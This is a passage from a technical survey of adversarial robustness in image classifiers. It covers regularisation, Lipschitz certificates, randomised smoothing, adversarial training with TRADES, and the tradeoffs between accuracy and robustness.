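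The overlap is limited evidence because the paper's intervals describe averages over different attacks, perturbation sizes and other settings, which makes them wide for reasons unrelated to dropout. Comparing pairs of networks that differ only in dropout might reveal a small consistent effect. The study also used tables of at most 123 traffic features, not images. *LipShiFT* (2025) reports tests of dropout rates from 0.1 to 0.6 in an image transformer designed for provable robustness, and concludes that batch size, the number of examples per training step, has more influence than dropout under attack.

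The type of attack can also reverse the apparent effect of regularisation. Zimmer and Karame distinguish transfer attacks, which build adversarial examples on a substitute network, from query attacks, which search using the target's outputs. They argue that a smoother network resists query attacks better but transfer attacks worse, because substitutes are usually smooth too and their examples carry over more easily to a smooth target. In their experiments, a lower learning rate improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, while a higher one improved robustness to query attacks by up to 28%. The robustness radius doesn't depend on what the attacker knows, so resistance to transferred examples is poor evidence of a large radius.

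### Weight decay and the direction of the boundary

The clearest evidence that weight decay can increase robustness comes from three linear digit classifiers trained by Szegedy and colleagues. With stronger weight decay (larger λ), the classifiers were less accurate but harder to fool. The table also shows their error on the training digits, both unaltered and with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.3.

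| λ | Training error | Test error | Distortion needed | Error with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 6.7% | 7.4% | 0.062 | 15.6% |
| 0.01 | 10% | 9.4% | 0.10 | 11.3% |
| 1 | 21.2% | 20% | 0.14 | 22.7% |

Going from the weakest to the strongest weight decay more than doubles the distortion needed to change the classifier's prediction. Shrinking the weights cannot explain this, because scaling a linear classifier leaves its radius unchanged. Weight decay must also have changed the directions of the weight vectors.

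Very strong weight decay keeps all the weights close to zero, so the classifier gives each of the ten digits a confidence of about 10%. We can then work out the direction of the weights. At the minimum of the loss, the gradient from the training examples balances the gradient from the penalty, which makes each class's weights proportional to the class's mean image minus the mean of all images. The boundary between two classes is therefore perpendicular to the line between their means. If the two classes are equally common, this direction gives the largest average distance from the boundary, counting the distances of misclassified examples as negative. But it does not depend on how the digits vary around their means, which fits the high error rates in the bottom row.

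The table therefore shows accuracy being traded for robustness, but the trade is not necessary. A network that Szegedy and colleagues built on an autoencoder (a network trained to reproduce its input) needed a distortion of 0.086 and had a test error of only 1.9%, which made it both more robust and more accurate than the linear classifier with the weakest weight decay.

Goodfellow and colleagues had less success with weight decay in a deep network. They used an L1 penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights, which suits the L-infinity norm because a change of ε per pixel can lower a linear score by ε times that sum. On the first layer of a maxout network, even a coefficient of 0.0025 was too strong, leaving the training error above 5%. Smaller coefficients let the network train but brought no benefit. They explain that weight decay overestimates the harm an adversary can do, because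 it keeps adding to the loss even when the margin is large enough to withstand the worst change, and it treats each class's score as if an adversary could attack it separately.

Research on long training runs gives conflicting results about weight decay. *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* (2024) measures local complexity, roughly how densely the linear pieces of a network are packed around the data. Late in training, local complexity falls and robustness improves. In a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits, local complexity fell earlier with stronger weight decay. But *Understanding the Importance of Massive Activations through Adversarial Robustness* (2026) cites a finding by Humayun and colleagues that weight decay delays this late change, so it uses none in most of its experiments.

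Even if weight decay reduces local complexity, a network with fewer linear pieces isn't necessarily robust, because a linear classifier has only one piece and can still be very fragile.

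## Building smoothness into the network

An upper limit on a network's slopes gives a distance within which the class at x stays the same. Given such a limit for the whole network, called a Lipschitz constant, a program can turn the margin at any input into a certificate by running the network once. Dropout and weight decay may reduce the slopes, but neither gives a certified distance.

### From a slope limit to a certificate

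Suppose that the list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in the L2 norm. The certificate follows in three steps:

1. Moving the input by δ changes the list of scores by a vector Δ of length at most L‖δ‖.
2. The gap between the top score and the score of a rival class j shrinks by Δ_j − Δ_c. For a given length of Δ, this is largest when one score falls and the other rises by the same amount, which gives √2‖Δ‖.
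3. The class can change only once some gap has closed, so √2·L‖δ‖ must be at least as large as the margin.

Therefore

ρ(f, x) ≥ margin / (√2·L).

In the L-infinity norm, the factor is 2 instead of √2 because each of the two scores can change by the full L‖δ‖, as *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity* notes.

The difficulty is finding L. Szegedy and colleagues bounded it layer by layer. If one layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 3 and the next by at most 4, the two together stretch them by at most 12. The most that a layer's weighted sums can stretch any distance is the largest singular value of its weight matrix. ReLU units and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several activations) never increase distances. For the eight layers of AlexNet, the product of these values is

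2.75 × 10 × 7 × 7.5 × 11 × 3.12 × 4 × 4 ≈ 790,000.

This leaves out the normalisation layers, which can add large factors. Even without them, a margin of 10 certifies a radius of only 10/(1.41 × 790,000), or about 0.000009. With pixel values from 0 to 1, changing one value by one grey level moves the image over 400 times that distance, so the certificate covers no digital image except x itself.

Szegedy and colleagues point out that a large bound does not imply that adversarial examples exist. The product of the layers' constants can be too large because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Suppose one layer multiplies its first input by 10 and its second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. The product of their constants is 100, but together they leave every input unchanged, so the true constant is 1. The steepest slope may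 also occur far from any photograph, or in a direction that changes the scores without closing the gap between them. The distortions that fooled AlexNet in their experiment correspond to an average L2 distance of roughly 2.5, more than 100,000 times the certified distance, and the true radius could lie anywhere between the two.

### Local bounds and gradient penalties

Hein and Andriushchenko obtain larger certificates by looking only at slopes near x. Let G_j(R) be the steepest slope of s_c − s_j anywhere within a distance R of x. The class cannot change within a distance of

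min { R, min over j ≠ c of (s_c(x) − s_j(x)) / G_j(R) }.

The cap at R is necessary because G_j(R) covers only slopes within distance R. A program can try many values of R and keep the best result.

The earlier one-unit network, with score x + 4 − 6·max(x − 1, 0), shows the gain. Its slope is 1 up to x = 1 and −5 beyond. At x = 0 the score is 4, so the global constant of 5 certifies a radius of 4/5 = 0.8. Within R = 1 of this point, the steepest slope is 1, so the certified radius is the smaller of R = 1 and 4/1 = 4, which is 1. The true radius is 2.

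On networks with one hidden layer of 1,024 units, the local bound certified radii up to about eight times as large as those from the global bound. Hein and Andriushchenko computed the local bound only for networks of this depth, because the amount of computation grows rapidly with each extra layer.

They also proposed a cross-Lipschitz penalty to make the slopes smaller during training. It adds to the loss the average of ‖∇s_i(x) − ∇s_j(x)‖² over all training images and all pairs of classes. Unlike weight decay, it penalises slopes with respect to the pixels. It is also unaffected by changes that raise or lower all the scores by the same amount, since these can't alter the class.

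For one handwritten 1, the smallest change the search found had an L2 length of 2.6 with this penalty, compared with 1.2 with weight decay and 1.1 with dropout. With the penalty, the altered digit looked halfway between a 1 and an 8, so the network's new label was reasonable. On CIFAR-10, the penalty made the smallest changes found two to three times as large for a 32-layer network, but test accuracy fell slightly and training took ten times as long. On German traffic signs, dropout gave clearly better accuracy than the penalty, and the changes needed to alter the network's classification were similar in size.

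For the 32-layer network, all these distances are upper bounds on the radius. The penalty flattens the scores only at the training images, and the search relies on the slopes of the scores, so the search may have missed closer adversarial examples.

### Skipping layers at random

Nayal, Mousatat and Rasheed (2025), in *Adversarial robustness through Lipschitz-Guided Stochastic Depth in Neural Networks*, try to limit L by skipping randomly chosen layers during training. A skipped layer passes on its input unchanged, so its Lipschitz constant is 1. If a layer's own constant is ℓ and the program skips it with probability p, the expected constant is p + (1 − p)ℓ. (The paper swaps p and 1 − p.)

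Nayal and colleagues' schedule skips deeper layers more often. In a 12-layer network, their formula raises the probability of skipping a layer from 3% at the first to 30% at the last. If every layer had a Lipschitz constant of 2, this would reduce the expected product from 4,096 to about 1,400, which is still far too large for a useful certificate. An average over randomly shortened networks also doesn't bound the full network, and Nayal and colleagues call verifying a global bound an open problem.

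In their test on CIFAR-10, a small image transformer trained with this schedule kept its clean accuracy (its accuracy on unaltered images) at about 91%. Its accuracy under the attacks in AutoAttack, at ε = 8/255, rose by nearly 3 percentage points to 31–32%. The average measured local Lipschitz constant also rose slightly, from 0.0111 to 0.0119, so greater smoothness probably doesn't explain the improvement. The network without skipping scored 28–29% under attack, while other ordinarily trained networks score close to zero at this ε. This difference suggests that the attacks were weaker than usual.

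### Layers that never increase distances

If every layer has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. The simplest way to achieve this is to divide each weight matrix by its largest singular value. But the matrix may then shrink vectors in most other directions, and the shrinkage compounds across layers. If each of 20 layers shrinks a difference between two images by 10%, only 12% of it reaches the scores. This makes the margins small, and therefore the certificates too. Designers therefore prefer orthogonal matrices, which preserve the length of every vector.

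*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways to train with such matrices. One adds a penalty on the difference between WᵀW and the identity matrix, which makes W only approximately orthogonal. Another computes W from an unrestricted matrix A by a formula such as W = exp(A − Aᵀ), which is orthogonal for any A. For a 2 by 2 matrix, this formula gives a rotation, and training adjusts the angle.

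The third way starts with an orthogonal matrix and multiplies it by a small rotation at each training step. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) used this in *LipNeXt* to train networks with up to two billion parameters. Their layers combine information from neighbouring positions by shifting some activations one place up, down, left or right, which preserves length. They replace ReLU with a function that takes the absolute value of three quarters of the activations.

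A network with a small Lipschitz constant L still needs large margins. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 had a margin of 10.2 but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of 0.24, which corresponds to a margin of only 0.34. To encourage larger margins, training programs often subtract an offset from the true class's score before computing the loss. A typical offset is √2·L·ε, the margin that a certificate of radius ε requires.

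### Randomised smoothing

Another approach leaves the network's layers alone and averages its answers over noisy copies of the input. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, describe the standard procedure, which they credit to Cohen and colleagues:

1. Choose a base classifier f and a noise level σ.
2. Make many copies of x and add fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number in each copy.
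3. Classify every copy with f and count the votes for each class.
4. Output the class with the most votes, or abstain if the count is too close.

The ideal smoothed classifier, g, gives x the class that f is most likely to assign to a noisy copy. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. Then

ρ(g, x) ≥ (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)),

where ρ is the L2 radius and Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal random number falls below with probability p. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the two values of Φ⁻¹ are 1.28 and −1.28, so the radius is at least 0.25 × 2.56, or about 0.64.

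This is again a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues explain that for any base classifier, Φ⁻¹ of a class's probability changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. The class has more than half the votes as long as this value is positive. In the example, the value starts at 1.28 and falls by at most 2 per unit, so the class keeps its majority within a distance of 0.64. The worst case is a flat boundary. If f has one at a distance of 0.64 from x, 10% of the noisy copies cross it, and moving x to the boundary produces a tie.

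The certificate applies to g, and f may still be fragile. One of the artificial classifiers described earlier changes the class of only one image in 6,145 but has an adversarial example one grey level away from nearly every image. If the program rounds the noisy copies to whole grey levels, about one copy in 6,145 changes class. A class with a 90% majority therefore keeps about 90% of the copies, so smoothing removes the fragility almost completely.

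Nobody can compute p_A exactly for a deep network, so the program estimates it. Jeong and Shin use 100,000 noisy copies per image to calculate a lower bound on p_A that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if the network gives every copy the same class, this bound is about 0.99993, which limits the certified radius to 3.8σ. A certificate means that, with 99.9% confidence, g gives the same class to every input within the stated distance. Hu and colleagues consider even this small risk of error unacceptable in security-critical applications. But reducing the risk to one in a million, with the same number of copies, lowers the maximum radius only to about 3.6σ.

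The base classifier must recognise images despite strong noise, which has a length of about 28 when σ = 0.5 in 3,072 dimensions. The usual solution is to train it on noisy images. Jeong and Shin also penalise predictions that vary between noisy copies of the same image. On CIFAR-10, adding this penalty to the best existing method raised the average certified radius from 0.785 to 0.799, counting the radius as zero for misclassified images.

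A denoiser removes noise before classification, so an existing classifier can be used without retraining. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) notes that the guarantee still holds because the denoiser and the classifier together are another base classifier. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) reports that diffusion models, the kind used to generate images, achieve state-of-the-art results as denoisers. In *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing*, Shpilevskiy, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapt the denoising to each image and report that this can improve both certified and clean accuracy on ImageNet.

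An L2 certificate guarantees much less in the L-infinity norm. Changing all 3,072 numbers of a small colour image by the same amount produces an L2 change about 55 times as large. A radius of 0.64 guarantees robustness to changes of only about three grey levels per value. For the 150,528 numbers in an input to VGG16, the same radius guarantees robustness to changes of less than half a grey level. *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks* (Meunier, Delattre and colleagues, 2021) cites proofs that the largest radius a given noise distribution can certify shrinks to zero as the dimension grows. The L2 formula above doesn't contain the dimension, so this limitation matters mainly for other norms.

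### Certified accuracy and cost

*Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) names randomised smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the leading approaches for L2 certificates. The usual measure is certified accuracy, the share of test images that a network classifies correctly with a certificate of at least the stated radius. The table shows results that Hu and colleagues report for Lipschitz networks. "Generated" means the training data included images from a diffusion model.

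| Network | Images | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 | Certified at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AOL (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% | – |
| LipNeXt, 256 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% | – |
| BRONet (2025), generated | CIFAR-10 | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% | – |
| LipNeXt, 512 million, generated | CIFAR-10 | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% | – |
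| BRONet (2025), generated | ImageNet | 52.3% | 40.7% | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion | ImageNet | 57.0% | 41.2% | – | – | – |
| LipNeXt, 2 billion, trained for radius 1 | ImageNet | 41.0% | – | – | – | 22.4% |

These L2 radii are small. On CIFAR-10, a change of 36/255 spread evenly over the image alters each value by about two thirds of a grey level, and a change of 108/255 by about two. The network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained withstood attacks with much larger changes on nearly three quarters of the test images, but there is no proof that it withstands every change of that size on those images.

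On CIFAR-10, the largest LipNeXt comes within about two percentage points of the clean accuracy of the ordinary networks that Crawford and Salvatore and their colleagues tested. It beats BRONet, which has about an eighth as many parameters, by 5.5 points in clean accuracy but only 1.3 points in certified accuracy at the largest radius. More training data also helps, though Brau and colleagues cite a measurement that each doubling of the training set adds only about 5% to certified accuracy. On ImageNet, training for a radius of 1 instead of 36/255 reduces clean accuracy from 57% to 41%.

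Hu and colleagues compare LipNeXt only with other Lipschitz networks, so the table doesn't show how it ranks against smoothing. Jeong and Shin's average radius of 0.799 on CIFAR-10 is nearly twice the table's largest radius for that dataset, 108/255. This suggests that smoothing is better suited to larger radii. But an average radius is a poor guide to clean accuracy, which smoothing with strong noise can reduce.

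The approaches also differ in their guarantees and running costs.

| Approach | Guarantee for a deep network | Cost of training | Cost of one certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-Lipschitz penalty | none | about 10 times the usual time | – |
| Skipping layers at random | none | little or no extra | – |
| Layers with constant 1 | L2 radius | special layers or a special optimiser | one run of the network |
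| Randomised smoothing | L2 radius of the smoothed classifier, usually with 99.9% confidence | training on noisy images, or a denoiser | thousands of runs, or 100,000 in Jeong and Shin's tests |

The cost of smoothing also limits testing, and Hu and colleagues note that most evaluations use at most 1,000 images.

### Does a global limit cost accuracy?

Rosca and colleagues object that limiting the Lipschitz constant over the whole input space forces a network to be smooth even where there are no data. In their example, limiting every layer of a small network to a constant of 1 severely reduced its accuracy, while a gradient penalty near the data did not. Hein and Andriushchenko object on similar grounds. They expect an ideal classifier's scores to be nearly constant within each class and to change sharply between classes, so the steep transitions would determine the global constant and make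 every certificate small.

Scores don't have to be flat within a class. The linear score 3a + 4b − 5, divided by 5, has a slope of 1 everywhere, and its certificate at (3, 1) is 1.6, exactly the true radius. Brau and colleagues describe networks designed so that the score similarly approximates the distance to the decision boundary. Scaling the scores doesn't change the predicted class, so a designer can give any network a Lipschitz constant of 1 without losing accuracy. Yang and colleagues also prove that a classifier with a limited slope can be perfectly accurate if the classes are far enough apart.

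The limit can still make training harder. With a constant of 1, the margin at an image can't exceed √2 times its radius. At a radius of 1, the softmax confidence is therefore at most about 80%, even if the network is right, and the cross-entropy loss still favours a larger margin than the network can reach. One remedy is to divide the scores by a number called the temperature before the softmax. Brau and colleagues report that higher temperatures increase certified accuracy at large radii but reduce clean accuracy.

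Limited layers can also represent fewer functions. With ReLU units, the usual way to build the absolute value |x| is to add max(x, 0) and max(−x, 0). If both layers must have a constant of at most 1, this construction gives only |x|/2, which halves the margin. Brau and colleagues cite a proof that no stack of such layers can produce |x| at full slope. One solution is to sort the activations in small groups instead of applying ReLU, since sorting preserves length. Another is the convex potential layer of Meunier and colleagues, which computes

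x − (2/‖W‖²) · Wᵀ·max(Wx + b, 0),

where ‖W‖ is the largest singular value of W. With a single input, W = 1 and b = 0, this is x − 2·max(x, 0) = −|x|, at full slope. Brau and colleagues also cite a 2025 theorem that ReLU networks with this kind of shortcut can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. It covers functions with a single output, and the question is still open for a list of class scores.

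Larger networks recover some of the lost accuracy. Hu and colleagues raised certified accuracy at radius 1 on 400 ImageNet classes from 22.9% to 30.0% by making their layers four times as wide. Adding layers stopped helping after 64. A transformer's sensitivity to input changes is harder to limit, because a standard attention layer, which lets parts of the input influence one another, has no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates as large as those of convolutional networks.

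Finally, a certificate is wrong if the program underestimates L. Many programs use the power method, which estimates a matrix's largest singular value by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose. The estimates approach the true value from below, so stopping early makes the certified radius too large. If the true constant of each of 20 layers is 5% above the estimate, the certified radius could be 2.7 times the correct one. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the reference program for Leino and colleagues' globally robust networks. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of the MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although many adversarial examples lay within that distance. LipNeXt avoids the power method, but it trains in low-precision arithmetic, so its constant of 1 depends on rounding errors staying small.

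## Training objectives that include the neighbourhood

Ordinary training minimises the loss only at the training examples. A designer can include the surrounding inputs by minimising either the average loss over each example's neighbourhood or the largest loss in it.

### Averaging the loss over nearby inputs

Chapelle, Weston, Bottou and Vapnik proposed vicinal risk minimisation in 2000. It replaces each training input xᵢ with a probability distribution over inputs near it, and gives all of them the label yᵢ. The vicinal risk is

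(1/m) · [average of L(y₁, f(x′)) over x′ near x₁ + … + average of L(y_m, f(x′)) over x′ near x_m].

The vicinal risk averages the loss over a distribution of inputs around each training input xᵢ, using the label yᵢ for all of them. This assumes that the true label does not change near xᵢ. If each distribution shrinks to the single point xᵢ, the vicinal risk becomes the empirical risk. With Gaussian distributions, minimising the vicinal risk amounts to training on noisy copies of the examples.

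Bishop showed in 1995 that for squared loss, small noise has approximately the effect of a penalty on the slope. Let s(x) be the network's output, g its gradient at x, and δ noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. To first order, s(x + δ) is s(x) + g·δ. The term g·δ averages zero and has variance σ²‖g‖², so

average of (y − s(x + δ))² ≈ (y − s(x))² + σ²‖g‖².

The curvature of s adds another term of order σ², proportional to s(x) − y. This term averages out if s(x) is close to the mean label at x, which is the output that minimises squared loss.

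The formula is exact for a linear model. With the score 3a + 4b − 5 and σ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1² × (3² + 4²) = 0.25 at every input, so the noise has the same effect as weight decay. In a deep network, the noise penalises slopes with respect to the pixels, which dropout on hidden units does not do directly.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, tested noise and a gradient penalty on CIFAR-10 and found that neither gave much protection. A network trained to keep its output stable under Gaussian noise classified 94.64% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 0.15% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255. A network trained with a penalty on the gradient of the loss scored 95.34% and 0%. The comparison has only one setting for each method, so a stronger penalty might have done better.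 But Goodfellow and colleagues had also found little benefit from training on noisy digits.

### Minimising the worst loss

Robust risk counts an input as a failure if any input in its neighbourhood gets a class other than the true label y. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, train networks to minimise a smoother version of it, the average over the training examples of

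max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(y, f(x + δ)).

For a linear classifier, a formula gives the maximum loss in the neighbourhood. With the score 3a + 4b − 5 and an L-infinity ε of 0.5, the worst change to the input (3, 1) lowers the score from 8 to 8 − (3 + 4) × 0.5 = 4.5. If the true class is positive, this raises the cross-entropy from 0.0003 to 0.011, and training minimises the larger value.

A deep network requires a search. Adversarial training alternates between two steps:

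1. In the inner step, the program starts from a random point in the neighbourhood of each image in a small batch and runs projected gradient descent to raise the loss. On CIFAR-10, with ε = 8/255, Mądry and colleagues use seven steps of two grey levels.
2. In the outer step, the program adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the altered images.

The program repeats the search for every batch because the worst changes depend on the current weights. The outer step nevertheless treats δ as fixed. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth losses when the inner step finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for ReLU networks, but the loss on the altered images still fell steadily in the experiments.

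Mądry and colleagues checked the inner step by running the search from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The end points were far apart, but their losses were nearly equal, with no outliers. The researchers conjecture that no other gradient-based attack would find much higher losses. These results are good evidence that the search is adequate for training, but they don't rule out isolated adversarial examples, so adversarial training doesn't certify robustness.

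Adversarial training can fail if the search for adversarial examples is too weak. When Mądry and colleagues used a single signed-gradient step with a large ε, the network overfitted to the examples that step produced and had no robustness to projected gradient descent. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) reports that its own fast method succeeded in only half of its runs. With an added safeguard, all four runs succeeded, reaching 50.45% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack at ε = 8/255. In the paper's comparison, only a multi-step method did better, and it took several times as much computation. According to Zhang and colleagues, adversarial training usually takes more than ten times as much computation as ordinary training.

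Training for robustness can also require a larger network. A straight line may separate two sets of points but cut through the squares of radius ε around them, so separating the squares can take a more complicated boundary. In the MNIST experiments, small networks were accurate after ordinary training but gave every image the same class when trained against the full search, apparently because they could not represent anything more accurate that was also robust.

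Larger networks did much better. On MNIST with ε = 0.3, one network classified 98.8% of unaltered digits correctly and 93.2% under 40 steps of search from a single starting point. With 100 steps and 20 starting points, accuracy fell to 89.3%. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255, accuracy was 87.3% on unaltered images, 56.1% after a single signed-gradient step and 45.8% after 20 steps of search. Each accuracy measured under attack is an upper bound on the true robust accuracy.

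The MNIST result also depends on a very large ε. With changes of up to 0.3 per pixel, Tramèr and colleagues turned about a fifth of their digits into ones that people read differently. A network that always agreed with people would therefore score at most about 79% by the original labels. If 89.3% is close to the MNIST network's true robust accuracy, part of its robustness comes from ignoring changes that alter the digit.

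### Natural error and boundary error

Zhang and colleagues split robust risk into two parts. An input x counts towards robust risk if some x′ within ε of it does not get the label y. Either f is already wrong at x, or f is right at x and wrong somewhere else in the neighbourhood. These cases cannot overlap and there is no third, so

robust risk = Pr[f(x) ≠ y] + Pr[f(x) = y, but f(x′) ≠ y for some x′ within ε of x].

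The first term is the ordinary risk, which they call the natural error, and the second is the boundary error. They state the result for two classes, but the argument works for any number of classes.

Suppose a network classifies 100 inputs as follows:

| | Class changes within ε | Class stays the same | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct at x | 20 | 75 | 95 |
| Wrong at x | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 24 | 76 | 100 |

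The natural error is 5% and the boundary error is 20%, so the robust risk is 25%. The adversarial frequency, which ignores the true label, is 24%. The two measures differ by the one input at which the network is wrong but stable. In general, robust risk equals adversarial frequency plus the share of such inputs. A constant classifier on two equally common classes has an adversarial frequency of 0 and a robust risk of 50%.

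Ordinary training aims only at the natural error. The brightness rule for images of lines has a natural error of zero, but its boundary error is 100% for any ε above 0.1. TRADES, the training method that Zhang and colleagues built on the split, has a term for each part:

L(y, f(x)) + β · max over x′ within ε of x of L(f(x), f(x′)).

Here f stands for the network's confidences in all the classes. The second term compares the output at x′ with the output at x rather than with y, so it penalises instability rather than mistakes. It can therefore use unlabelled images too. The search for x′ has to start slightly away from x, because the gradient of this term is zero at x.

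The next table shows how β changes the balance for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Zhang and colleagues estimated robust risk with 20 steps of search, so the last two columns are lower bounds.

| β | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 8.7% | 64.8% | 73.5% |
| 1 | 13.0% | 42.3% | 55.3% |
| 5 | 18.3% | 31.1% | 49.4% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 5 increased the natural error by nearly 10 percentage points and reduced the boundary error by about 34. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, the same change reduced the robust risk from 8.9% to 4.4% and increased the natural error by only a quarter of a percentage point.

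These estimates depend heavily on the attack. A larger TRADES network with β = 6 had an accuracy of 56.61% under 20 steps of projected gradient descent, but 81.58% under an attack that used L-BFGS. Zhang and colleagues also list five earlier defences that made gradients hard for an attacker to follow. Better attacks had reduced the accuracy of these defences to between 0% and 15%.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

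In an early experiment, training on adversarial examples improved accuracy on ordinary test images. Szegedy and colleagues mixed a regularly refreshed pool of adversarial examples into the training set of a small MNIST network, and its test error was below 1.2%. Networks of the same size had about 1.3% with dropout and 1.6% with weight decay alone. The improvement over dropout could be chance, since 0.1% of the test set is ten digits, but the improvement over weight decay is at least 40 digits.

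Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, found that adversarial training raised ordinary accuracy with few training examples, especially on MNIST. With the full training sets, it usually lowered accuracy, and more so for larger ε.

| Images | ε | Unaltered: ordinary → adversarial training | Under attack: ordinary → adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
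| MNIST | 0.1 | 99.31% → 99.36% | 29.45% → 95.05% |
| MNIST | 0.3 | 99.31% → 97.37% | 0.00% → 89.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | 92.20% → 89.64% | 0.99% → 69.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4/255 | 92.20% → 86.54% | 0.08% → 57.79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 92.20% → 79.57% | 0.00% → 41.93% |

Training on an equal mix of unaltered and altered images recovered some of the lost accuracy. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation size of 8/255, accuracy was 84.72% on unaltered images but only 37.56% under attack.

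Tsipras and colleagues argue that making a classifier robust can unavoidably reduce its accuracy on unaltered inputs, and prove it for artificial data. The label y is 1 or −1. The first input number equals y 95% of the time and −y otherwise. The other 10,000, say, are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0.03y and variance 1. Each of these has the sign of y only 51% of the time, but their average does 99.9% of the time. An adversary who can change every number by 0.06 can shift their means from 0.03y to −0.03y, so a classifier that relies on their average is almost always wrong under attack. A classifier that uses only the first number is 95% accurate with or without the attack.

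No classifier can be highly accurate both with and without the attack. An input is atypical if its first number has the wrong sign, which happens 5% of the time. After the attack, a typical input looks exactly like an atypical input of the opposite class. A classifier with 99% accuracy makes errors on only 1% of all inputs, so it gets at most a fifth of the atypical inputs wrong. It therefore gets at most a fifth of the attacked typical inputs right, which limits its accuracy under attack to 0.95 × 20% = 19%. This limit applies to every classifier with that accuracy, so more training data would not help.

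In a simpler example from Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the true class alternates in stripes of width ε. A perfect classifier has a robust risk of 100%, because the other class is always within ε, while a constant classifier has a robust risk of 50%.

In the striped example, the assumption that nearby inputs share a class fails everywhere. In the other example, the two classes overlap. Neither is a good model of photographs if real classes are well separated, and Yang and colleagues proved that a classifier can be both accurate and robust when classes are separated. On their view, the tradeoff between accuracy and robustness comes from the training methods. One sign of this is that adversarially trained networks overfitted in their experiments and were much more robust on training images than on test images.

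Tsipras and colleagues accept that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier may exist for a given set of photographs. But they argue that current networks may get some of their accuracy from fragile features, so robust training would still make them less accurate by stopping them from using those features.

In practice, robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the 186 robust networks on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, with ordinarily trained ones. Where accuracy figures existed for exactly the same architecture, the robust networks were on average 7.9 percentage points less accurate on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255, and 8.5 points less accurate on ImageNet at 4/255. These averages include many old networks. The ten most robust networks on CIFAR-10 average 93.65% accuracy on unaltered images, against 99.5% for the best ordinary network of any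 design.

About a quarter of the robust CIFAR-10 networks had extra training data, and many of the ordinary baselines use older training recipes, so the comparisons may understate the accuracy loss from robust training. But the best robust networks now beat those of 2017 in both accuracy and robustness, so the early trade-off was not a fixed limit. The evidence suggests that current methods for robust training do reduce accuracy, but no theorem shows that this loss is unavoidable for photographs.

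### What fitting every label costs

Networks often interpolate, fitting even the wrong training labels. According to Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, doing this smoothly takes a very large network. Suppose there are m training examples with d input numbers each, and the labels contain noise of variance σ² that no function of the input can predict. If a function with p adjustable parameters brings the mean squared training error down to σ² − a, for some a > 0, then its Lipschitz constant is at least of the order of

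(a/σ) · √(md/p),

ignoring logarithmic factors. The theorem assumes isoperimetry, which means that the outputs of any slowly varying function bunch tightly around their average, as they do for points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere.

The main idea of the proof is to ask how likely a smooth function is to fit random labels of 1 and −1:

1. Take one function with Lipschitz constant L. Because its outputs bunch together, it can't equal 1 on many inputs and −1 on many others. One of the two values has a probability of at most about exp(−d/L²).
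2. About half of the labels have each value, so the function fits all m of them with a probability of at most about exp(−md/L²).
3. A family with p parameters behaves like roughly eᵖ separate functions. One of them is likely to fit only if p is at least about md/L², so L must be at least about √(md/p).

MNIST has 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. For a model with 60,000 parameters, the square root of (images × pixels / parameters) is 28. Reducing it to 1 requires about 47 million parameters.

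In a discussion they call highly speculative, Bubeck and Sellke compare the law with the MNIST experiments of Mądry and colleagues. In those experiments, accuracy under attack jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at about 3 million. If the digits vary in only 15 to 150 dimensions, the law requires 1 to 10 million parameters. For ImageNet, assuming 14 million images and an effective dimension in the thousands, they suggest 10 to 100 billion parameters, far more than the robust networks of the time had. They also cite an effective dimension of about 40, which would lower the estimate to about 0.6 billion, and some of those networks may already have had that many.

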